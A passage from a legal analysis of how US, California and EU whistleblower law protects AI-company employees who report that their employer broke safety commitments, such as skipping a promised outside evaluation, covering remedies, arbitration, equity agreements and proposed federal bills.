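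If the developer's SB 53 framework names an evaluator, the engineer might argue that the developer chose that organization to hear about safety problems. The California statutes give this argument little support, because being named in the framework does not give the evaluator authority over the developer's staff or make its analysts the developer's employees.

Her argument would be much stronger if the developer had hired the evaluator to run its anonymous reporting channel. SB 53 requires a process for disclosing information "to the large frontier developer", and the evaluator would be receiving reports on the developer's behalf. The EU Directive expressly lets an outside organization run an employer's reporting channel. Under either law, the engineer would need to use that channel rather than send a private message to a friend on the evaluation team.

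A framework can also help an employee who refuses to mislead an evaluator. Suppose the framework promises the evaluator every internal test result, and a manager tells an engineer to withhold the worst ones. Withholding them would violate the framework and therefore SB 53, so section 1102.5 should protect her if she refuses. Whether the section would protect her if she sent the results to the evaluator herself against orders is less clear, even though the developer had promised to send them.

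In the skipped-test case, the evaluator already knows that it never had access to the model. The engineer would be revealing that the developer gave the model to its whole staff anyway, which the evaluator may not know. She should tell her manager or the Attorney General before she tells the evaluator. If her job includes arranging the evaluator's access, she can ask the evaluator whether the test took place, which is an ordinary part of her work and reveals less.

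Under a federal contract, section 4712 may protect reports to an outside evaluator if the evaluator is a subcontractor and the reports go to its staff responsible for investigating misconduct. An analyst who only measures what a model can do would probably not qualify as a recipient.

### Rivals and industry bodies

A company that spent heavily to keep a safety commitment has good reason to want to know whether its competitors kept theirs. But a rival is the riskiest recipient for a report, because disclosure to a competitor is the main harm that trade-secret law exists to prevent. No whistleblower statute specifically names competitors as recipients of protected reports, and the Illinois provision for contracting organizations is at best an uncertain exception.

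The rival may not want the information either, because receiving it could lead to a trade-secret suit. A federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A company that gets an unexpected message from a competitor's engineer would be wise to have its lawyers review it before its researchers read it. The ruling does little to protect the engineer, whose own employer could still sue her.

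Antitrust law gives companies another reason to control these conversations. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and exchanging information can be part of such an agreement. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court held that cardboard box makers violated Section 1 by telling one another their recent prices on request, even though they had not agreed on what to charge.

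An engineer who writes to a friend at another company is unlikely to break antitrust law by herself, because she has not made an agreement between the two companies. The risk grows if managers on both sides start using such messages to coordinate. A competitor learns little about the market if she says only that the developer skipped a test, but a great deal if she adds that it did so to launch on a certain date at half the usual price.

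A safety purpose does not excuse a restraint on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Developers that learned of a broken pledge and jointly agreed to delay their own releases would face a similar problem. Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

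The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers warnings about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities. If a developer has made an engineer its contact for the Forum, she may be authorized to report a vulnerability there. A skipped test is none of these, so it falls outside the agreement as the Forum described it. The Forum is also a private organization whose funders include the companies an employee might complain about. A report to it is not a report to a government agency, even if its members have made promises to the government.

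### Journalists

American whistleblower law treats government and private workers very differently when they talk to the press. The law for federal employees protects most disclosures of danger, no matter who receives them. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to save money by taking marshals off some overnight flights, and the government fired him. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that federal whistleblower law could protect his disclosure because no statute specifically prohibited it.

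Private employees seldom have similar protection. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, and state laws that let journalists protect their sources do not stop a company from firing a source it has identified. The Boeing auditors argued that a news story could lead to action by Congress or a regulator, but the court held that this did not make a reporter a permitted recipient.

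Workplace safety law has offered broader protection. In *Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction* (1982), a federal judge in Kansas held that this law protected a worker who had talked to a newspaper about hazards on the job. That would help an employee of an AI company who reported a danger to its staff, but most fears about frontier models concern harm to people outside the company.

If the engineer tells a newspaper about the skipped test, she probably has no protection under the main California or New York statutes, even though she would be protected if she reported the same facts to the state's attorney general. She could try a public-policy claim in California, but a court may be reluctant to protect a disclosure that the legislature left out of the statute. The EU Directive would protect her only in the limited circumstances where it allows public disclosure.

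Going public may still be the quickest way to get a company to act. But the engineer would depend on staying anonymous, and OpenAI's inquiry reportedly began when a company tried to find the source of an article.

### When employees speak together

Labor law can protect some public statements that whistleblower law doesn't. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this right can cover appeals to people outside the workplace. Employees may therefore talk to journalists about their pay, their hours or how the company treats people who complain. The act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and senior researchers who direct other people's work may count as supervisors.

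The statement has to concern the employees' own working lives. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses called a state hotline to report that their nursing home was too hot. The National Labor Relations Board held that section 7 did not protect the call because they made it for the patients' sake and not their own. Employees who warn that a model could hurt the public face the same problem.

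Employees who protest together can lose the protection of federal labor law if they attack the company's product. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minnesota who wanted paid sick leave put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick employees. The franchise fired six of them, and a federal appeals court upheld the firings in *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017) because the posters were so damaging to the business. A group of AI employees who told customers that a model was unsafe, without mentioning working conditions, would have a weaker claim to protection, because the sandwich workers' posters were part of a real labor dispute.

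According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in July 2026 asking for ways to slow AI development. They were acting together, but mostly about public policy. The signers had little to fear in practice, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. If a group of current OpenAI employees protested the October dismissals, they would have a better claim under section 7, because fear of being fired for talking to an evaluator is a concern about their own jobs.

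The skipped test could also become a labor issue, because the developer gave the untested model to its own staff. If the engineer and several colleagues objected to having to use a model that could read their messages and act from their accounts, they would be complaining about their working conditions. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act would probably protect them if they took that complaint to a journalist, provided they discussed only those conditions and revealed no trade secrets. It would probably not protect the engineer if she went alone and talked only about the developer's broken promise to the public.

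## What protection is worth: proof, remedies and silencing agreements

An engineer whose report qualifies for legal protection can still lose her case, or win too little to make up for losing her job. She has to prove that the developer punished her for the report. Developers seldom admit this, though the one in the invented case does. If she wins, she recovers mostly lost pay, but much of an AI employee's wealth is in shares. Some employees have also signed agreements that discourage reporting.

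### Proving why the company fired her

California law and Sarbanes-Oxley use nearly the same two-step test as section 4712, the statute for federal contractors. The employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal, meaning that it played some part. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

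Wallen Lawson, who looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's stores, told the company's ethics hotline that his supervisor had ordered him to mix slow-selling paint in shades nobody had asked for, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. PPG ended the practice but left that supervisor in charge of him. Some months later it fired him for missing the goals of a performance plan, and he had often missed his sales targets. A federal judge ruled for PPG because Lawson could not show that its reason for firing him was a pretext.

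The California Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022) that an employee can pass the first step of a retaliation claim even if the company's reason for disciplining or firing them is genuine, as long as retaliation also contributed. SB 53 uses the same test for covered employees. This should help AI safety staff, because a developer can find some real fault with almost anyone who handles confidential material under deadline pressure.

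The federal test comes from *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Trevor Murray was a UBS strategist whose research for clients had to be independent of the bank's traders. He complained to a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to support their strategies, and UBS fired him about a month after his second complaint. A jury found for him, but a federal appeals court in New York threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find retaliatory intent. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that an employee must prove that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not "retaliatory intent", which it took to mean something like animus. *Lawson* does require retaliatory intent, but the two rulings are probably closer than they sound, because neither requires evidence that a manager disliked the employee.

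Murray then lost his verdict again. The trial judge had told the jury that a report is a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit majority found this too loose, because the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. If a company asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower, her report has affected how the dismissal happened but may not have helped cause it. On November 24, 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear Murray's second appeal, according to SCOTUSblog, so he still had no award more than thirteen years after UBS fired him.

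Murray argued that the narrower test would stop employees from relying on evidence such as the employer's knowledge of the report and close timing, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). That may overstate the effect, since a jury can still infer a cause from such evidence. Other federal appeals courts, including the one that covers California, have used the looser wording, so an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco may find it easier to prove a Sarbanes-Oxley claim than a colleague in New York would.

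### The January 2026 dismissal at OpenAI

In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. She had criticized a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI told her the firing was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI fired her after a leave of absence, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. Sayidali and colleagues report that the firing came within weeks of her objections, which included concerns about child safety, and that OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those objections.

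No public evidence shows who is right. If Beiermeister brought a whistleblower claim in California, she would have to show that she had reported something she reasonably believed was illegal, not just opposed a product. The timing would help her, because since 2024 California has presumed retaliation, unless the employer rebuts it, when a dismissal follows a protected report within 90 days.

The rest of the case would depend on OpenAI's records of when the colleague complained, who investigated, whether the people who decided to fire her had discussed her objections, and what happened to others accused of similar conduct. An employee usually sees such records only after suing. Under *Lawson*, OpenAI could have sincerely believed the complaint and still be liable if her protected objections also contributed to the firing. It would then have to prove that it would have fired her over the complaint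 alone. Huo reported that OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026 also give conflicting reasons for those dismissals.

### What an employee can win

| Law | What she must prove about the cause | Main remedies | Deadline | Can the employer require arbitration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Her report contributed | Damages, injunction, legal fees, fine of up to $10,000 | Three years for most claims | Usually |
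| SB 53, section 1107.1 | Her report contributed | Injunction and legal fees, plus other state remedies | None stated, probably three years | Usually |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Her report contributed | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses, legal fees | 180 days | No |
| Dodd-Frank | The employer acted because of her report; courts differ on the exact test | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees | Generally six years | Often |
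| False Claims Act | In most courts, it would not have fired her otherwise | Reinstatement, double back pay, other losses, legal fees | Three years | Often |
| EU Directive | Only that she reported and suffered harm; the employer must then justify its action | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Set by national law | No |

The California fine of $10,000 is about ten minutes' revenue for a company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million a year. LawAI contrasts the fine with the $1 million maximum for other violations of the act and doubts that the smaller fine would deter a large developer.

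A private lawsuit can cost the company far more. Bio-Rad, a California laboratory supplier, fired its general counsel, Sanford Wadler, after he reported suspected bribery in China. In 2019, a federal appeals court set aside his Sarbanes-Oxley verdict but let him keep nearly $8 million, including $5 million in punitive damages, on his claim that the firing violated California's public policy. Proskauer reports a $34.5 million Sarbanes-Oxley settlement in March 2025 for a former executive of two energy companies. Both men were senior, and sums this large are unusual.

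Murray's smaller award of $903,300 consisted of $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for other harm, and the court added about $1.77 million for legal fees and costs, according to the law firm Miller Nash. The fees and costs were nearly twice the damages, so few employees could afford such a case if the loser did not have to pay them. Murray lost the whole award when the appeals court threw out his verdict.

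Back pay is also poorly suited to AI jobs. Suppose the developer fires the engineer, who earns $400,000 a year, and she loses $3 million in unvested shares that she would have received had she stayed. Six months later she finds a job at the same salary. Courts subtract what an employee earns elsewhere, so she would recover $200,000 in salary, or $400,000 if Dodd-Frank doubles it. A court can also compensate her for the shares, which are most of her loss, but it would have to estimate how long she would have stayed and what the shares would have been worth.

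An injunction may help a dismissed employee more than money, because it can get her back to work while the case continues. Under the text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA, a covered employee can get one if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer violated the whistleblower section. When deciding on temporary relief, the court must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the developer may still discipline her for unrelated conduct. LawAI notes that other employees who report violations of SB 53 can also seek injunctions under the Labor Code.

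Sarbanes-Oxley has a similar but less reliable remedy. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates these complaints for the Labor Department, can order a company to reinstate an employee before the case is over, and an appeal does not suspend the order, according to National Law Review's *Litigating SOX Whistleblower Claims*. But Proskauer reports that a federal appeals court declined to enforce one such order in October 2024.

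### Short deadlines and private hearings

The 180-day limit under Sarbanes-Oxley is easy to miss, especially for someone who spends months negotiating her departure. If she files in time and the Labor Department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of her filing, she can start again in federal court. She has much longer to file under California law. In Ireland, where the developer's other engineer works, an employee generally has six months to bring a claim for unfair dismissal but only 21 days to ask a court to keep her in her job in the meantime.

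Many American employers have staff agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Congress exempted Sarbanes-Oxley claims from such agreements in 2010, but two federal appeals courts have held that it did not exempt Dodd-Frank retaliation claims. California passed a law to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court blocked it in 2023. So if the engineer signed an arbitration agreement, the developer can probably keep her section 1102.5 claim out of court.

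She could still win before an arbitrator, who should apply the same law. But arbitration is usually private, and its decisions do not bind courts. If AI companies arbitrate most of these disputes, employees may wait a long time to learn whether the law protects a report that a company broke its safety framework.

### Equity and exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage it, according to Sayidali and colleagues. If he refused, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, which is pay an employee has already earned. That is almost 200 times the maximum fine California can impose on an employer for retaliating. He refused anyway, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

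In May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel former employees' vested equity. It dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from them, except where the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. In July, Anthropic said it had used such terms in some severance agreements, would not enforce them, and was removing them from its standard forms. A former employee with a written release can hold the company to it, but someone who leaves next year has only a company policy, which could change.

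A developer can influence staff through their shares in other ways. Employees of a private company can often sell their shares only in sales the company arranges, so a worker who expects to be left out of the next sale if she speaks up may keep quiet even if her contract allows her to speak. This matters less at Anthropic now that its shares trade publicly.

Several laws limit what these agreements can forbid:

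- Section 1102.5 bars California employers from adopting rules that stop employees from reporting suspected violations to the government.
- SB 53 extends this to covered employees' warnings of catastrophic risk.
- The SEC's Rule 21F-17 protects communication with that agency.
- Another California law stops employers from using exit agreements to prevent staff from discussing conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful, and it does not limit whom they may tell.

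The last of these goes furthest, because it can stop a company from using an exit agreement to silence someone who talks to a journalist about a violation of SB 53. But it does not cover lawful conduct. If skipping the test broke only a voluntary pledge, a developer could still pay a departing engineer not to discuss it publicly, as long as the agreement let her make the reports the law protects.

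It is less clear whether the developer could use equity she had already earned as that payment. California forbids employers from withholding earned wages until a worker signs a release, but courts have not treated every kind of equity as wages.

A confidentiality clause can deter employees from reporting even when it is void. An engineer who reads that she may not share confidential information "with any third party" may not know that the law makes an exception for the Attorney General, and asking the company's lawyers would alert them to her plans.

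### How retaliation complaints end

The best official figures come from OSHA, which publishes the outcomes of complaints under each law it handles. The table gives the totals for fiscal years 2018 to 2023. It includes the nuclear safety law because nuclear engineers who report skipped precautions resemble AI safety staff more than most Sarbanes-Oxley complainants do.

| Outcome | Sarbanes-Oxley | Energy Reorganization Act (nuclear) |
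|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Settled | 156 (19%) | 43 (27%) |
| Dismissed | 466 (58%) | 91 (57%) |
| Employee moved the case to federal court | 89 (11%) | 6 (4%) |
| Withdrawn | 83 (10%) | 17 (11%) |
| Total | 803 | 159 |

Employees almost never won a finding in their favor, but about a fifth of those who complained under Sarbanes-Oxley settled. OSHA's table does not give the terms, so a settlement could mean a year's pay or just a neutral reference. It also omits the outcomes of cases that employees took to federal court, which may have included some of the strongest.

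Earlier figures were similar. The Labor Department upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and dismissed 1,066 between 2002 and June 2010, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). The most detailed academic study, law professor Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), examined more than 700 case files from the law's first years. Employees won 13 of the 361 complaints that investigators decided (3.6%) and 6 of the 93 that judges decided on appeal within the department (6.5%), according to The D&O Diary, a blog on corporate liability.

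Moberly, quoted in Fulcrum Inquiry (2008), explains that nearly all the cases employees lost before judges failed on threshold legal questions, such as whether the employee had reported the right kind of misconduct to the right person, worked for the right kind of company, or filed on time. Few employees got to argue about why the company had fired them. An engineer who reports a broken voluntary promise is weakest on these same questions, so she may lose before the contributing-factor test can help her.

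Lawyers for employers explain the low success rates differently. Michael Delikat, a lawyer at Orrick, told Treasury & Risk (2007) that companies resolve many disputes before anyone files a complaint, and that some complainants are disgruntled or raise matters the law does not cover. He is probably right that early settlements remove some strong cases from the figures. But a dismissal doesn't prove that a complaint was weak. An audit found that about 80% of OSHA's investigations in the year to October 2009 had missed at least one essential step, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*.

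OSHA's whistleblower staff also fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, when the agency took on 3,352 complaints, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The Labor Department has proposed moving 38 of those employees to a new office that would handle cases under every law except the general workplace safety statute. The engineer's Sarbanes-Oxley complaint would go to that office.

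The 1% rate of favorable findings doesn't measure an AI engineer's chance of winning, because none of these figures separates out AI employees. The figures also omit suits under California's section 1102.5, which employees can file directly in court and which may be the best claim for many AI staff. Well-paid engineers can hire a good lawyer more easily than most workers, but they also have more equity to lose.

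AI cases are only starting to reach the courts. A former xAI engineer has sued in California, claiming the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. If a court reaches the merits, it may have to decide whether he reported illegal conduct or only risks.

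## Proposals to close the gap by statute, company policy or agreement

A bill in Congress would protect AI workers who report illegal conduct or serious danger, but not an engineer who can show only that her company broke a promise. A second proposal would help her more if the promise appears in a published safety framework, but it would also suspend some state laws. To protect reports of every kind of broken commitment, Congress would have to go further than either proposal, or companies would have to bind themselves by contract.

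### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect people who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability", or conduct they reasonably believe is one.

An AI violation can be any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Under the second definition, a skipped test is good evidence that the developer responded badly to a danger, particularly if its own framework requires the test for such a model. But the engineer must also have reason to believe that the danger existed, and courts have usually wanted more evidence of danger than a missing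 precaution.

The wording may also leave early warnings unprotected. If an employee reports a danger on the day she finds it, the company has not yet failed to respond, so it could argue that she reported no violation. Congress could avoid this by protecting reports of the danger itself.

An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. This definition requires neither illegality nor danger to the public, so it would cover some broken voluntary commitments. If a developer promised to keep its model weights on isolated machines and then copied them to an ordinary server, an employee could report the lapse even if nobody had tried to steal them. Skipping a promised test would qualify only if it left the model easier to steal.

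The bill's coverage of federal violations would also help by supplying the ban on retaliation that the FTC Act lacks. A false claim to customers about a model's testing would probably count as a federal violation connected with AI, so the bill could protect an engineer in Texas who reports the developer's outdated brochure. It could also protect an OpenAI employee who tells only her manager that the company has misled investors about testing, which neither main securities law does today. A breach of California's SB 53 would not count by itself, because it violates state law.

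The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to the U.S. Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Bullock and Arnold note that it would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

An employee who wins would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. She would have to complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years for the court case, but its Labor Department procedure comes from an aviation law that gives employees only 90 days to complain. Unless Congress adds a longer deadline,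 someone who spends four months negotiating her exit before complaining could lose her claim.

### The defense-bill amendment

S. 1792 has made little progress. The Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley publicized a letter from 22 groups urging the Senate's health and labor committee to act on the bill. As of June 2026, however, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) listed no action since the bill was referred to that committee 13 months earlier.

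That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also submitted an amendment to the annual defense bill, one of more than 230 that senators submitted on June 24 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate left it on the table, meaning senators had not debated it but could call it up later. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the amendment is nearly identical to S. 1792 and has the best chance of a vote, because Congress has to pass the defense bill. They also say it adds protection for contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

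Neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have passed by early December. Negotiators from both chambers usually settle the defense bill's final text at the end of the year, and they can include provisions that never had a separate vote. But S. 1792 will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first.

### The draft Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill on AI safety and the workforce, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would require large developers to implement and comply with their published safety frameworks, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Breaking a framework would therefore violate federal law, and section 113 would protect employees and contractors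 who report violations.

If the developer made its promise in its framework, the draft would give the engineer a claim in any state without requiring her to show danger. It would therefore help her more than S. 1792, even though that bill has the better-known danger test.

| | S. 1792 | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of federal law connected with AI | Covered | Covered |
| Danger without a violation | Covered if the company failed to respond | Unclear |
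| Security lapse that could allow theft | Covered | Only if it violates federal law |
| Breach of a published framework | Not by itself | Covered for large developers |
| Breach of a pledge to a government or rival | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| State AI laws | Unaffected | Partly suspended for three years |

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the lack of protection for warnings of danger "a serious defect". Bullock adds that protecting only reports of violations would accomplish little, because state laws such as California's already do so. That understates what section 113 offers. It would cover contractors, whom California's law leaves out, and employees in states with weak laws, and it would keep claims out of arbitration.

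Section 113 of the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) may also protect warnings of danger. It extends to "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the whistleblower law for federal employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers. A dismissed engineer could argue that the reference would be pointless unless it gave private workers the same protection. The developer would answer that those paragraphs concern only government employees and that the sponsors' summary mentions only violations. One added sentence would resolve the ambiguity, and Bullock reports that Trahan's office seemed willing to consider a change.

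The framework duty would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, while section 113 has no expiry date. In the fourth year, the whistleblower law would still be in force, but an engineer who reported a broken framework might no longer be reporting a federal violation.

The full draft does not appear to have become a formal bill. In July its supporters introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the act in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The act does not appear to have become law.

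### Would preemption remove the state protections?

For three years, section 121 of the draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It exempts laws of general applicability and common-law remedies. California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act apply to every industry, so they should remain enforceable. Employees should also still be able to bring common-law claims for dismissals that violate public policy.

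The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* expects the clause to affect SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois most. Without those laws, the surviving whistleblower statutes would cover fewer violations. The draft would mostly make up for this by creating its own framework duty. Under section 1102.5, an engineer in San Francisco could then report a breach of the federal duty instead of a breach of SB 53.

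An employee would still lose some protection under the draft. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the draft forbids only those a developer knowingly makes in its transparency reports. A misleading blog post about outside testing would violate SB 53 but not the draft.

The fate of section 1107.1, which lets covered employees in California warn of catastrophic risks, is less clear. It applies only to frontier developers, so it isn't a law of general applicability, but it governs how they treat their staff, not how they build models. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). The Court held that California's ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk, as applied to slaughterhouses, in effect regulated how they operated, which federal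 law did not allow the state to do. On that approach, section 1107.1 has a good chance of surviving, because a developer can obey it without changing how it trains or tests its models.

The engineer would be worst off if Congress kept the preemption clause and dropped the framework duty. Skipping the test would then break neither state nor federal AI law, so she would have to find a false statement or a danger to report. Preemption is also the part of the draft most likely to keep it from passing. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a broader, ten-year version from another bill.

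### A statute for published commitments

Congress could directly protect employees who report broken commitments. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin proposed widening S. 1792's definition of an AI violation to include a company's failure to follow its internal safety and security protocols. She argued that the wider definition would have covered concerns about OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o. Wilson and colleagues would instead protect reports that a company has broken its public commitments.

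Public commitments are a better basis for a law than internal protocols. An agency can't easily tell whether a company has broken a protocol the agency has never seen, and if the law covered internal rules, a company with detailed ones would face more reports than a careless company that wrote nothing down. A workable statute might protect an employee who reasonably believes that her employer has materially departed from a specific safety commitment that it published or made to a government and has not publicly withdrawn. "Specific" would exclude slogans, and "materially" would exclude minor lapses such as publishing a safety report a day late. A company could still change its mind by publicly withdrawing the commitment.

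Such a law would cover the engineer's report of the skipped test whether the promise appeared in a framework, a joint statement with rivals or the White House Accord. She would need to show what the developer had promised and that she had good reason to think the evaluator never had access. The law would not cover a confidential agreement between developers unless Congress added signed agreements to the definition.

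New Jersey already has a law of this kind for health workers. It protects them when they report patient care that violates a professional code of ethics, even if the care breaks no law. But in *Hitesman v. Bridgeway* (2014), the state's highest court ruled against a nurse who had reported infections at a nursing home, because the nursing code he cited did not govern his employer's conduct and the home's own code contained no standard for controlling infections. A promise to test models "appropriately" would raise the same difficulty under an AI law, because it sets no clear standard.

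The recipient would also need a way to act on the report, since an attorney general can't prosecute a company for a lawful breach. The law could direct that reports go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, and let it publish confirmed breaches without naming the employee.

### Company policies

Developers can protect these reports through company policy without waiting for Congress, and some have published policies that come close to doing so. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible noncompliance with the policy anonymously, and a further policy to protect them from retaliation. It also promised that non-disparagement agreements would not stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets any employee report potential violations of it under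 the company's published Raising Concerns Policy, which forbids retaliation.

These policies cover breaches of voluntary commitments without requiring the employee to show illegality or danger. An engineer at either company who told the designated officer about a skipped test would be using the policy as intended. But if the company fired her for it, she might have no way to enforce the policy.

Courts sometimes treat a company policy as part of an employee's contract, but employers can usually prevent this by stating in the policy that it is not a contract. In *Lobosco v. New York Telephone* (2001), a man said his employer had fired him despite a promise in its manual to protect people who reported misconduct. New York's highest court rejected his claim because the manual also stated that it was not a contract. Companies can also change their policies. The California Supreme Court held in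 *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that an employer may end an open-ended job-security policy after a reasonable time and with reasonable notice.

A developer that wanted to be bound could put the promise in each employment contract and equity agreement. The contract would name the people an employee may tell, perhaps including the outside evaluator, and exempt those reports from its confidentiality terms. It could also use the contributing-factor test, let the employee sue in open court, and provide that all her shares vest if the company fires her for a report. For an engineer with $3 million in unvested shares, the vesting term would be worth far more than double back pay.

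In California, a large developer could make the promise more binding by including it in its SB 53 framework. Firing the engineer for her report would then violate the framework and therefore the statute. She still couldn't sue under SB 53 for that violation, but the Attorney General could seek a penalty.

### Clauses in pledges between companies

Companies that sign a joint safety pledge could also agree to protect employees who report that a signatory has broken it. No public AI pledge appears to contain such a clause. The clause would need to specify who receives reports, forbid retaliation and state that employees may enforce it themselves.

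The last part matters because an employee doesn't sign the pledge. American contract law lets an outsider enforce a contract if the parties intended it to benefit her, but courts look closely at what the parties promised. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), workers at foreign factories tried to enforce labor standards in Wal-Mart's contracts with its suppliers. A federal appeals court rejected their claim because Wal-Mart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but had not promised the workers that it would. The pledge would also have to be a contract, and the White House Accord is not one.

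Clothing brands and unions signed a similar binding agreement on factory safety after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. It gave workers a complaints process and protected their right to refuse unsafe work. The unions later took two brands to arbitration, and one settled for $2.3 million. But individual workers could not start an arbitration, and few AI engineers have a union to do it for them. Signatories to an AI pledge could solve this by copying the clause into their own employment contracts, so each engineer could sue her employer directly.

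The recipient should be neutral, such as an ombudsman paid by all the signatories, rather than a rival. The ombudsman could confirm that the developer skipped the test and tell the other signatories only that, which would protect trade secrets and reduce the antitrust risk. Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered to a defense bill, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information in good faith about certain AI security risks. The exemption would make such pledges easier to write, but it would not stop an employer from firing a whistleblower.

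In the invented case, the engineer would tell the ombudsman that the evaluator never had access. If the developer fired her, she could sue for breach of contract even though skipping the test was legal. The developer could end her protection by withdrawing from the pledge. Requiring a year's notice before withdrawal, and continuing to protect earlier reports, would stop a company from leaving the pledge in order to fire her.

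### Leaks, tactical reports and weaker promises

All of these designs give employees more freedom to share confidential information. Bullock and Arnold think S. 1792 keeps technical secrets from competitors by limiting who may receive a report. Their argument is convincing for reports to regulators but less so for reports to Congress, because the bill lets an employee tell any member, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say on the floor. Congress could reduce the risk by directing reports that contain model designs or details of dangerous capabilities to staff with secure systems.

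An employee who expects to lose her job might also report a trivial breach to make herself harder to fire. This is a real concern under S. 1792 because its contributing-factor test holds the company to a high standard of proof. A company can meet that standard with good records from before the report, but it may fail if it never wrote down its complaints about her. Limiting the law to material breaches of specific promises would remove many tactical reports, because an investigator can quickly check, for example, whether a promised test took place. That limit would do less about employees who sincerely misread a vague framework, and the reasonable-belief standard would protect some of them.

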